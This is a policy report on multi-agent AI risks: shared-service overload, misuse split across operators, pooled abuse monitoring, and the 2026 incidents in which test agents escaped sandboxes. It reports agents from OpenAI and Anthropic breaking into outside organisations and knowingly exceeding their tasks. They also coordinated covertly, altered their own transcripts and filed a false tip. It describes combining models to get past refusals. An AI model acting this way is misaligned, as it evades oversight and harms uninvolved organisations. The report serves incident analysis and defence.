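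Limits on delegation also help with long chains. If the companies could reduce the 50 steps to 20, the job would succeed 82% of the time with no checks (0.99²⁰). This is often the easiest remedy, because removing an unnecessary handover requires no new software. How much it helps depends on how many handovers are unnecessary.

### When remedies overload a shared service

Many of these remedies add load to the services they are meant to protect. The freight companies' booking tool can handle 1,000 calls a minute and normally receives 900. If it stops for one minute, 900 calls are waiting when it returns. New calls leave room to clear only 100 of these a minute, so catching up takes nine minutes.

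That assumes the agents don't retry. If they send each delayed call twice more, and the tool has to process every copy, the backlog becomes 2,700 calls and takes 27 minutes to clear. It may not clear at all, because new calls get stuck behind the old ones and the agents start repeating those as well. Retries also multiply from one service to the next. If the agent, its client software and the booking tool each make up to three attempts, a single booking can result in 27 requests to the carrier's system (3 × 3 × 3).

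Something similar prolonged the Amazon outage. After the database returned, a system that manages Amazon's physical servers had to renew a huge number of connections. Many renewals timed out and went back into the queue, which slowed the others. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system before it recovered.

Checks add to the load even when they work perfectly. If the agents made a second call to confirm every booking, normal demand would rise to 1,800 calls a minute, far beyond the tool's limit. Confirming one in ten would bring demand to 990, which is within the limit but leaves only 10 calls a minute for clearing a backlog. Recovery from a one-minute stoppage would then take 99 minutes instead of nine.

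Xing and Lin acknowledge that backups and checks use a lot of computing power. They suggest *adaptive redundancy*, which means running more checks when risk is high and fewer when it is low. This saves capacity on ordinary days, but it could make an outage worse if every company increased its checks just as the shared service came under strain.

The booking tool's quotas would stop one company's retries from crowding out the others, but the companies can also reduce demand themselves. They could limit retries to 5% of normal traffic, capping the total at 945 calls a minute, and wait a random, increasing time between attempts so that retries do not all arrive together. They could also check dates against the port's schedule instead of the booking tool, which would give them more independent information and leave the tool free for bookings.

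## Misuse divided among several operators

Checking a date against the port's schedule works because a wrong date conflicts with something outside the shared records, but deliberate misuse may leave no such conflict. Suppose a smuggler hires all three freight companies through a business that none of them has reason to doubt. The broker's agent books a truck, the warehouse's agent schedules a dock, and the customs filer's agent prepares a declaration from the documents it receives. Every request comes from a paying customer with permission to make it, and every agent does what its operator intended.

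When a customer divides a harmful job among several operators, the harm lies in the job's purpose, which only the customer knows. Each system works as its operator intended, so there is no malfunction for an investigator to find or an engineer to repair.

Isolation makes that purpose harder to discover. The measures that stop the warehouse from reading the broker's negotiations, or one tenant from inferring another's prompts, also mean that each operator sees only a fragment of what the customer is doing. Guidance on multi-agent systems often omits this problem. Reid and colleagues, for example, exclude cases in which people break the rules they have agreed to.

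A single company can also see misuse only in pieces. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, observe that most research on detecting abuse considers one session at a time. An agent typically starts each session afresh, but the person using it remembers the earlier ones. Some business customers also have agreements under which a provider keeps no record of their messages, which protects trade secrets but removes the evidence that would connect sessions.

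### Safe models in combination

Before releasing a model, developers usually test whether it could help someone cause harm. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that such tests can miss what a person could do with several models. They paired capable models that refused harmful requests with weaker ones that were less likely to refuse, and the capable model never had to produce anything harmful. They compared each pair with its members working alone. On one type of harmful task, the pair with the largest gain succeeded in 43% of attempts, while neither model exceeded about 3% alone.

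Other pairs gained much less. One weaker model succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with the same capable partner. The percentages are rough because language models wrote the test questions and judged the results, and all the models are now obsolete. The more durable finding is that success generally rose when either model in a pair improved. A developer's safety test can therefore go out of date when another company releases a model.

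Company policies were slow to address misuse divided among several operators. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reported that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind focused on attacks against each company's own models and did not mention harmful combinations of models.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) later measured how well a provider can detect misuse spread over many of its accounts, in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They mixed simulated attacks with ordinary traffic and compared a monitor that judged each conversation separately with one that also considered related activity in other accounts.

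| Ordinary conversations for each harmful one | Attacks caught, separate monitoring | Attacks caught, pooled monitoring | Ordinary conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 81% to 87% | About 2% to 3% |
| 100 | 55% | 66% | 1.5% |

Pooling helped and also caught attacks earlier. But a third of the attacks still got through in the harder test, and pooling's advantage shrank as ordinary traffic grew. Real traffic probably contains far less than one harmful conversation in 100. The test also covered only one provider, which had access to all its own records. Competing companies would have to find the same patterns with much less information.

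### What one developer could see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas, and users paid to keep messaging them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas that had talked with at least 25,000 people.

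The studio gave separate jobs to models from different providers. Claude wrote the personas' messages, another company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired to make the apps convincing, and an image model produced profile pictures. The table compares the parties' views. Anthropic describes only its own in detail, so the other rows are inferences from each party's role.

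| Party | What it could see | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Instructions and messages resembling an ordinary companion app | How the studio advertised the apps and charged for them |
| Provider of the reply model | Short suggested replies | Who was sending them, and to whom |
| Provider of the image model | Requests for portraits | Where the portraits appeared |
| App stores | The apps and their publishers | Which profiles were automated |

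According to Anthropic, neither the deception nor the charging was visible in any exchange. Its investigators could probably see more of the operation than the other providers could, because the studio had also used Claude to build the apps. Anthropic banned the accounts, shared its findings with the other AI companies, and gave Apple and Google details about the publishers. It also published web addresses and app names that anyone could look for in their own records.

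Claude might have limited the harm by behaving better. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including harm to people who disclosed a serious illness, yet kept replying in character. But a refusal would have ended only Claude's part, and the studio could have tried another model.

A model's refusal may achieve little. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI had seen the plan and the report but none of the work in between, so its investigators had to search social media for a hashtag named in the report. The matching posts they found did not appear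 to come from OpenAI's models.

The same user mentioned Chinese models running on local computers. No outside provider monitors a model that people run on their own machines, so sharing information between providers would not reveal what those models did. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's commentary, *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, warns that more sophisticated actors may choose such models, or other providers, to avoid being watched. It is unknown how many do so, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already reported an increase in cases where people appeared to be using several models.

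### Ways to connect the fragments

*Verified customers* would make it harder for people to start again under a new name. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) explains that a provider can link a person's sessions only if it has a stable way to identify that person. People can open more accounts, but identity and payment checks make each one more expensive. Bans achieve little while new accounts are cheap. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in a campaign to copy Claude's abilities, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic can now require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale.

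*Persistent agent identity* would let operators recognise an agent they had dealt with before. But if every company saw the same identifier, they could combine their records and follow all of a customer's business. An intermediary could give the broker and the warehouse different identifiers for the same agent, and link the identifiers only when someone presented evidence of misuse. This would work only with identity binding, which ties an agent to a person or company, because a smuggler can easily start a new agent.

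*Reporting channels* let an operator report a suspicion. Chan and colleagues include incident reporting in their proposed infrastructure, so that people and agents can report a harmful agent they encounter. If the warehouse's staff noticed that a container did not match its paperwork, they could alert a named contact at the customs filer. Signed logs that investigators can combine would help afterwards, but only once someone had a reason to examine them.

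*Shared warning signs* are technical details from a case an operator has already investigated, such as the web addresses in the dating case. Another operator can search its own records for these details without receiving anyone's messages, much as the banks in the Swift trial did with fraud patterns.

All of these measures can identify the wrong person. Anthropic describes attackers who used a victim's stolen API key for about three weeks, during which their activity would have appeared to come from the key's owner. In another case, an account suspected of sensitive biological research turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers behind it. Whoever holds the data therefore needs a way to correct it. One workable arrangement would be:

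| Remedy | Who would hold the data | Who could challenge an error |
|---|---|---|
| Verified customers | An identity service, which tells the provider only that the customer passed | The customer, with an appeal to someone outside the service |
| Persistent agent identity | An intermediary independent of the operators | The agent's operator, for example by showing that someone stole its key |
| Reporting channels | The sender and the recipient of each report | The customer named in the report, with a delay if notice would ruin an investigation |
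| Shared warning signs | A clearing house that receives no messages or customer files | Anyone affected by a match, and the clearing house must send corrections to every recipient |

### False alarms among 10 million accounts

Suppose several providers pool their monitoring and cover 10 million legitimate accounts, plus 50 that belong to people engaged in serious misuse. Even a test that wrongly flags only 0.1% of legitimate accounts would flag 10,000 of them. If it also caught 45 of the 50 real cases, only 45 of the 10,045 flags, or about 1 in 223, would be correct.

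If each flag takes half an hour to review, the providers spend about 5,000 hours on them, or 112 hours for each real case. At least half the flags would be right only if the test flagged no more than 45 legitimate accounts, or about 1 in 222,000.

The figure of 50 is an assumption. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse from March 2025 onwards, but these were a sample and can't be used to estimate how common such accounts are. The 0.1% rate may be too low, since the pooled monitor that Brown and colleagues tested wrongly refused 1.47% of ordinary conversations in its harder test. At that rate, if errors were independent, a customer with 50 conversations would have about a 52% chance of at least one mistaken refusal (1 − 0.9853⁵⁰).

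Requiring a further condition before anyone acts can greatly reduce false alarms. The table shows two possibilities. In the first, a reviewer clears 99% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the correct ones. In the second, three providers each test all the accounts, and nobody acts unless at least two flag the same account. Because each provider sees only part of the activity, its test catches 30% of real cases instead of 90%.

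| Rule | Legitimate accounts flagged | Real cases caught | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled test | 10,000 | 45 of 50 | 0.4% |
| Pooled test, then a reviewer | 100 | About 40 of 50 | 29% |
| Flags from two of three providers | 30 | About 11 of 50 | 26% |

The last rule lets providers share flags without revealing the underlying activity, but it misses nearly four-fifths of the real cases. Its figure of 30 false flags also holds only if the providers make independent errors. A legitimate security researcher may look suspicious to all three for the same reason, just as similar models make the same mistakes. The rule would then flag far more than 30 innocent people.

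The response to a flag matters as much as the flag's accuracy. If a flag leads only to a closer look, most of the 10,000 customers never notice. If every member automatically closes the flagged account, a customer flagged by mistake could lose all its suppliers, when it would once have lost only one.

### Privacy, competition and exclusion

Privacy advocates can object that pooled records are sensitive even if they contain no messages. A list of which agents a law firm uses, and when, could reveal a merger. Governments may also demand access. The officials behind the campaign in OpenAI's report were trying to silence dissidents, and a register linking people to their AI use would help them. Supporters of sharing reply that operators can share only signs from investigated cases and delete them after a fixed period. The clearing house would then have no general register to hand over. This reply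 is convincing only if operators must have real evidence before they share a sign.

Competition law raises a different problem, because the companies sharing warnings are often rivals. If they exchange customers' names and spending, they can use the information to divide up the market or keep prices high. An agreement to refuse the same customers can be an unlawful boycott. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. That statement was about technical information, so companies that want a common blacklist can rely on it less. They would face less legal risk if each company made its own decision from its own evidence.

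Identity checks can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. A new business may lack the right documents, and a small company that buys access through a reseller may share an account with strangers. To limit this, supporters would require strong checks only for the most dangerous capabilities and leave ordinary use open. Anthropic similarly argues that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer advanced biology capabilities, because its filters cannot reliably distinguish a drug researcher from someone developing a weapon. This approach spares most customers, but a capable scientist without a recognised institution could still lose access, so these programmes would need a route for independent applicants.

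### What a standard could ask for

A standard could require operators to share specific warnings without letting them search one another's customers. Its main requirements might be:

- **Checks that match the risk:** An operator verifies customers before giving them access to dangerous capabilities, and does not demand identity documents for routine work.
- **Evidence before sharing:** An operator sends a warning only after investigating a case. The warning states the reason, the operator's confidence and an expiry date.
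- **Local searches:** Each recipient looks for the sign in its own records. Messages and customer files stay where they are unless a court or another lawful authority orders their release.
- **Separate decisions:** A match justifies a review. The recipient needs evidence of its own before it closes an account, except for a short suspension when harm appears imminent.
- **Notice and correction:** The customer learns the reason as soon as it is safe to say, and can appeal to someone who did not make the decision. If the appeal succeeds, every recipient of the warning must correct its records.

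Among the freight companies, the customs filer could confirm that a declaration is false and send the clearing house the registration number of the business behind it. The broker and the warehouse would search for that number and review any matching jobs. Neither would learn about the customs filer's other clients.

Operators should also publish how many warnings they sent, how many led to a confirmed case and how many they withdrew. Outsiders could then tell whether the share of correct warnings was closer to 1 in 4 or 1 in 200.

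## The 2026 agent incidents: missing rules or rules not applied?

In the best-known incidents of 2026, AI developers were testing their own agents, and the agents broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. Warnings about suspicious customers would not have helped, because no customer caused these incidents.

Some argue that ordinary security practice, properly applied, would have prevented these incidents. The TechRadar columnist who tried to score OpenAI's test environment thinks the July attack on Hugging Face would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. Others argue that the incidents exposed gaps that no existing rule covers. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news story about the company's investigation, OpenAI concluded that *alignment*, or making models behave as their developer intends, had failed as much as security.

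Security agencies from five countries had already released general guidance on securing agentic AI by 1 May (Edwards, 2026, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*). It covered third-party components, monitoring and human oversight. But it was mainly for organisations using agents in critical infrastructure and defence, so a developer could reasonably have doubted that it applied to a research test.

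### Warnings at OpenAI from May to July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and it had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. The agents were supposed to work alone and had no direct internet access, but they all got software packages from one internal service that could reach the internet.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that the package service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. The boundary between the agents and the boundary between the agents and the internet therefore both failed at that service.

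The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Exchanged messages through the service, then reached the internet | An internal team saw examples of both |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, blocked the known routes, told the software's supplier about a flaw, and resumed testing |
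| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert, told Hugging Face on 20 July and went public the next day |

The agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) also reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

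METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but took part anyway.

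Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on the response. The dates support that reading. The agents first reached the internet through the service 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, yet OpenAI reports that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message exchange or understand its importance.

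The evidence on this point comes almost entirely from OpenAI. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and focused on 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations that would also identify what in training caused such behaviour and check whether the developer's planned remedies address those causes.

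Training is also the best argument that something new happened, because standard advice on cleaning up a computer does not cover what a model learned while the computer was faulty. Rebuilding a compromised server normally removes whatever an intruder left on it. OpenAI rebuilt the package service in early July, which erased the agents' messages. But it had trained the model that led the attack while the earlier messages and internet access were available. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that serious unauthorised communication increased during one of the training runs, and that training had reinforced some of the agents' probing of their surroundings. The model may therefore have brought these habits into the rebuilt environment.

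### An open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its model Claude reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. All six involved test environments belonging to Irregular, an Israeli company that evaluates models' hacking abilities.

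The boundary between the test machines and the internet failed. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review. In the most serious case, Claude gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

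The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems belonged to a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped, but only after breaking into a system. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

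Such runs are easy to miss in spot checks. If Anthropic had read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random, it would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. An automatic alarm on outgoing connections would have been a much better safeguard than spot checks.

In a similar case, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model reached the internet from a test environment run by the evaluator Irregular and exploited a flaw in another organisation's service, according to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. OpenAI also reported a case involving Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face attack, and so did a Google case involve the same evaluator. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* reports Irregular's explanation that the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases came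 from one problem in its test environment. This was a correlated failure, in which competing developers had the same weakness because they used the same supplier.

### How long the affected organisations waited

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement nine days after the break-in began. Hugging Face had already found and contained the intrusion but did not know whose agents were responsible.

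Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents and at least 88 days after the earliest one, which was in April. The two organisations it reached first had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the incidents. A notification deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident could have saved at most three days. To shorten the rest, the companies would have had to monitor the tests as they ran.

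Other cases also took months. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) reports a delay of 84 days for an incident involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and about four months for Google's case. He also cites a tip to police that went undetected for 72 days. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

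### Four kinds of cause

| Failure | Main cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents could communicate | Rule not tested | OpenAI intended to isolate them but gave them a service that did not separate its users |
| Testing continued after the June alert | Rule not followed | Staff identified the activity but did not contain it |
| A model trained while the boundaries were failing | No rule | Existing guidance covered compromised computers, not what a model learns from them |
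| Anthropic's and Meta's models reached the internet | Misunderstanding over who controlled the connection | Nobody confirmed that it was closed |

The second classification is debatable. NIST's general cybersecurity framework already covered incident containment, so there was a rule to follow. But it was written for intrusions, and the on-call staff may have had no instructions on when to treat an agent under test as an intruder. OpenAI is still reviewing how it handles such cases.

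Google's case probably belongs with Anthropic's and Meta's because it involved the same evaluator, but that alone does not prove that the cases had the same cause. The 84-day delay in the Medicare case is evidence of slow detection or notification, and any of the four causes could lead to either.

The cases better support the view that developers failed to apply or test existing rules. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet connection before the tests and monitoring the logs during them could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. OpenAI's case is more mixed because its agents found previously unknown flaws, but earlier containment would have given them less time to find and share those flaws.

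### Responsibility between a developer and its evaluator

Engadget reported that Anthropic blamed Irregular. Anthropic's own account describes failures on both sides and says the company is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is a sensible way to repair the tests, but it does not settle who pays for the damage or who should have checked the connection.

Irregular maintains that no model escaped a sandbox. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been set up for the tests and that the company fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The fix came too late to help organisations that the models had attacked months earlier.

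Irregular published its own review on 14 August. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) notes that the review does not state how many tests ended in attacks on real systems. The computer scientist Alan Woodward accused the company of making several compromises sound like one. Without a total, a developer that uses Irregular and knows only about its own case cannot tell how widespread the fault is.

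Suppose the freight broker hires a company to test its agent. The broker assumes the tester has closed the internet connection, while the tester assumes the broker wants it open. Their contract could prevent this by making one party responsible for closing the connection and the other for checking that it is closed. Before the agent starts, an ordinary program on the test machine could try to reach a harmless outside address, and the test would go ahead only if the attempt failed.

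Both companies should also be able to stop the test. Whichever company finds an affected organisation should notify it without waiting to settle who was at fault. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents asked for clear responsibilities across suppliers and other partners.

### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST's AI standards centre (CAISSI), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The document sets out voluntary practices for incidents that occur while organisations train or evaluate agents. The US government now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general. According to ExecutiveGov, members of a NIST consortium group on monitoring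 and containing agents gave feedback on the document.

The agencies define a *control incident* by three conditions:

- One or more agents take significant actions.
- Neither the operator nor an adversary directed those actions.
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge.

An event can be a control incident even if the policies are implicit and nobody outside the operator is harmed. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

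Anthropic's cases seem to meet this definition. Anthropic had told Claude to attack, but only within an exercise, and Claude attacked real companies. The agencies' examples include exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error, so the open connection does not exclude these cases.

The table summarises the practices, drawing on the National Law Review for the later ones, and compares them with the incidents.

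| Practice | Main measures | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Restrict each agent's access and communication, and expect it to find flaws | OpenAI's agents shared one package service |
| 2. Readiness | Set severity criteria, hold drills, use outside auditors and have senior leaders approve risks | Staff let a test continue after the June alert |
| 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, the software around it and the network | Irregular's open connection went unnoticed for months |
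| 4. Secure monitors | Keep monitors and logs out of agents' reach, and test them | OpenAI's agents altered parts of their own transcripts |
| 5. Evidence | Preserve the models, logs and environments needed for an investigation | OpenAI kept the package service's stored data after the July outage |
| 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected agents and pause similar ones | OpenAI stopped all use of the main model on 25 July, five days after linking its agents to the attack |
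| 7. Recovery | Confirm that controls work before restarting | Agents reached the internet the day after tests resumed |
| 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited | OpenAI's agents also used accounts on four other services |
| 9. Government | Meet legal reporting duties, then voluntarily share other incidents and near-misses | The events of May and June would have qualified |
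| 10. Public information | Share details early where appropriate | Irregular did not publish a total |

### Whether the practices would have helped

The first and third practices would probably have prevented the Irregular cases. The agencies recommend a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway for any network access agents need. If the companies had used both, an attempt to reach an unlisted system would have failed and raised an alarm. But Anthropic and Irregular already believed the connection was closed, so another written rule would have made little difference unless somebody tested it.

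The most useful measure for OpenAI would have been to restrict communication between agents, for instance by giving each test its own temporary package service. This would have used more computing power, but an agent that found a flaw could not have passed it on to hundreds of others through a shared service.

The recovery practice might not have been enough. One way to check new controls is to replay the agents' earlier actions and see whether the controls stop them. In early July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, and the agents then found others. A replay could have shown that the old routes were closed and still missed the new ones. OpenAI would also have needed either to remove the common service, as it did after the attack, or to let testers look for new routes before it restarted.

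The same practice does address the training problem. The agencies want developers to avoid recovery methods that reinforce the behaviour behind an incident or make later misbehaviour harder to detect. This goes beyond conventional security advice, but leaves developers to work out how to do it.

Clear instructions also help, but they cannot replace a boundary. The agencies recommend telling agents what their task includes and what is off limits. Anthropic had not told Claude where it could look for its target. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software it uses for customers could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. Even if that reduction had applied equally to all 700 attackers, about seven would have remained.

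Monitoring may also miss incidents. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the agent transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors use, which is a good reason to keep those logs beyond an agent's reach. *Anthropic finally admitted the obvious* (claudenews, 2026), an unsigned commentary on a report by The Verge, says that in October Anthropic was cutting its internal evaluations off from the internet. It adds that Anthropic could not yet rely on its monitoring to catch such behaviour, and mentions a model that submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, apparently the tip Parnes cites. Disconnecting the tests protects outsiders even when monitoring fails, but tests that need live websites become less realistic.

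### Affected outsiders and prompt injection

Parnes criticises the ten practices for focusing more on developers than on the organisations their agents attack. Nine of them concern what a developer does before or after an incident on its own systems, or what it tells the government and the public. The eighth is mainly about affected parties, but the National Law Review's summary of it gives no deadline in days. The practices give an organisation that nobody has notified little help in recognising an attack by an agent or finding out who runs the agent.

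Parnes also objects to the exclusion of prompt injection. The agencies treat an action caused by an injected instruction as instructed, so they do not count the injection as the primary cause of a control incident. Suppose the broker's agent deletes the warehouse's dock schedule. If the agent did so without direction, the deletion could be a control incident. If it followed a command that an attacker had hidden in a cargo description, the agencies would treat the case separately. The warehouse has lost its schedule either way, and it cannot tell which happened without the broker's logs. Mondaq's *The Containment Failure We Warned About Just Happened Again* makes a similar point about the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, in which different causes led to harm that looked the same to the affected companies.

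The distinction is also difficult to apply when agents influence one another. OpenAI describes an agent that doubted it should act against Hugging Face and paused until another agent told it to go ahead. The first agent's action was instructed if the second agent counts as an adversarial source; otherwise, both acted without instruction. It is unclear from the definition which reading applies, although the attack as a whole was plainly a control incident.

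The narrower scope makes sense. A developer can reduce uninstructed behaviour by changing how it trains a model, whereas prompt injection calls for separating untrusted text from instructions. Combining the two in one set of statistics could hide which was growing. Prompt injection can still count as a cybersecurity incident under the existing definition, so excluding it here does not leave it without rules.

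The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that the practices are particularly for unreleased, advanced agents with reduced safeguards. The developers of those agents are the obvious people to address first because they control the models and hold most of the evidence.

These reasons are stronger for prevention than for notification. The broker might need weeks to establish why its agent deleted the schedule, but the warehouse needs to restore the schedule and change any exposed passwords immediately. The duty to notify should therefore depend on what the agent did to the warehouse, regardless of the cause. NIST could take this approach in the update to its general incident-response guidance. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunctions and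 other unintended actions. The same notification rule could apply to both.

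## Who should set the rules, and how they can be enforced

NIST could add a common notification rule to its guidance, but it could not make the broker follow the rule. The warehouse would need a contract, a law, or the help of someone who controls a service the broker needs. So people who agree on what a rule should contain still disagree about whether industry, governments or the owners of shared resources should be in charge of it.

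Reid and colleagues identify gaps in coordination between operators that neither markets nor voluntary standards close, but they make no policy recommendations.

### Industry, government or the owner

Supporters of voluntary industry standards argue that they can change faster than laws. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and by July 2026 its maintainers had replaced the way client and server open a session. A 2025 law requiring the old method would have been out of date a year later. By comparison, the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's main duties for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027. Supporters also argue that the engineers who run these systems know which checks are practical and can withdraw a bad rule without waiting for a parliament to act.

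The case for binding public rules is that outsiders bear much of the harm. Suppose a broker could prevent $100,000 a year in expected losses by spending $40,000 on isolation, but $90,000 of those losses would fall on warehouses, importers and strangers. The precaution is worthwhile overall, but the broker would spend $40,000 to save itself $10,000. Spread over 20,000 loads a year, the isolation would add $2 to the cost of each, and a rival that skipped it could charge less. A law that applied to both would remove that advantage. It would also give some protection to organisations like Hugging Face, which had no part in choosing OpenAI's precautions.

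The owner of a shared resource has the most direct power to enforce rules. The booking tool's provider can refuse a request within milliseconds, without going to court and regardless of where the broker is based. It also has the traffic records and a reason to act, since it suffers when the tool is overloaded. But it could use the same power to shut out a competitor.

Industry standards also carry a competition risk, because rivals have to work together to write them. AI users have accused the leading platforms of breaking antitrust law by collaborating, though the accusation is unproven. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reports that a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. Standards bodies usually reduce this risk by holding open meetings and keeping prices and customers off the agenda.

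### From a proposal to an enforced rule

The three groups often handle different stages of the same rule. In the earlier truck booking, for example, a service must refuse a token meant for another service. The table shows which group handles each stage of that rule.

| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | An engineer publishes a draft | Companies treat one person's idea as an agreed standard |
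| Specification | A standards group settles the exact wording | Developers ignore it |
| Conformity test | A tester sends the booking tool a token marked for the records store, and the tool must refuse it | The test misses other faults |
| Contract or law | The broker's contract requires the tool's provider to pass the test every year | A small broker cannot negotiate such a term |
| Enforcement | The broker stops using the tool or claims damages after a failure | No other tool serves the same carriers |

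In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a way for software to name a token's intended recipient. Six years later, WorkOS found that developers still often skipped this step. Evidently, a good specification has little effect until someone tests whether software follows it and failure has consequences.

The words "draft" and "standard" can also mislead. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft on the IETF's site, where it expires after six months unless the writer renews it. When a working group adopts a draft, the group agrees to work on it without endorsing its contents. The IETF publishes finished documents as RFCs, only some of which are standards. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) hosts community groups, whose reports are not W3C standards. A supplier that advertises support for "an IETF draft" may be following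 a proposal that nobody else has endorsed.

### Standards bodies in December 2026

Flanagan (2026) writes in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that new groups appear almost weekly, although she found less duplication between the W3C and the IETF than she expected. The table lists the bodies whose work is most relevant to isolation and interfaces.

| Body | Published | Drafts and plans |
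|---|---|---|
| NIST | Identity tenets and incident practices, both voluntary | Practical identity guide and updated incident guidance |
| Linux Foundation, including its Agentic AI Foundation | MCP and A2A | Later versions of both |
| IETF | OAuth and its extension for detailed permissions | Most proposals written specifically for agents |
| ISO/IEC | Standards for managing AI, auditing AI management and securing cloud services | Further AI standards |
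| CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | General standards, many adopted from ISO/IEC | Standards to support the EU AI Act |

NIST's AI standards centre, then called CAISI, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three tasks for the initiative: helping industry develop standards, supporting open-source protocols, and funding or conducting research on agent security and identity. The announcement explicitly favours industry-led standards.

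By December, the agency's work on agents had produced guidance but no binding rule. MeriTalk describes plans for separate guidance on incidents involving agents and a review of how operators should keep logs. Voluntary guidance can still become compulsory when buyers require it in contracts. The US Department of Defense, for instance, requires many contractors to follow NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information.

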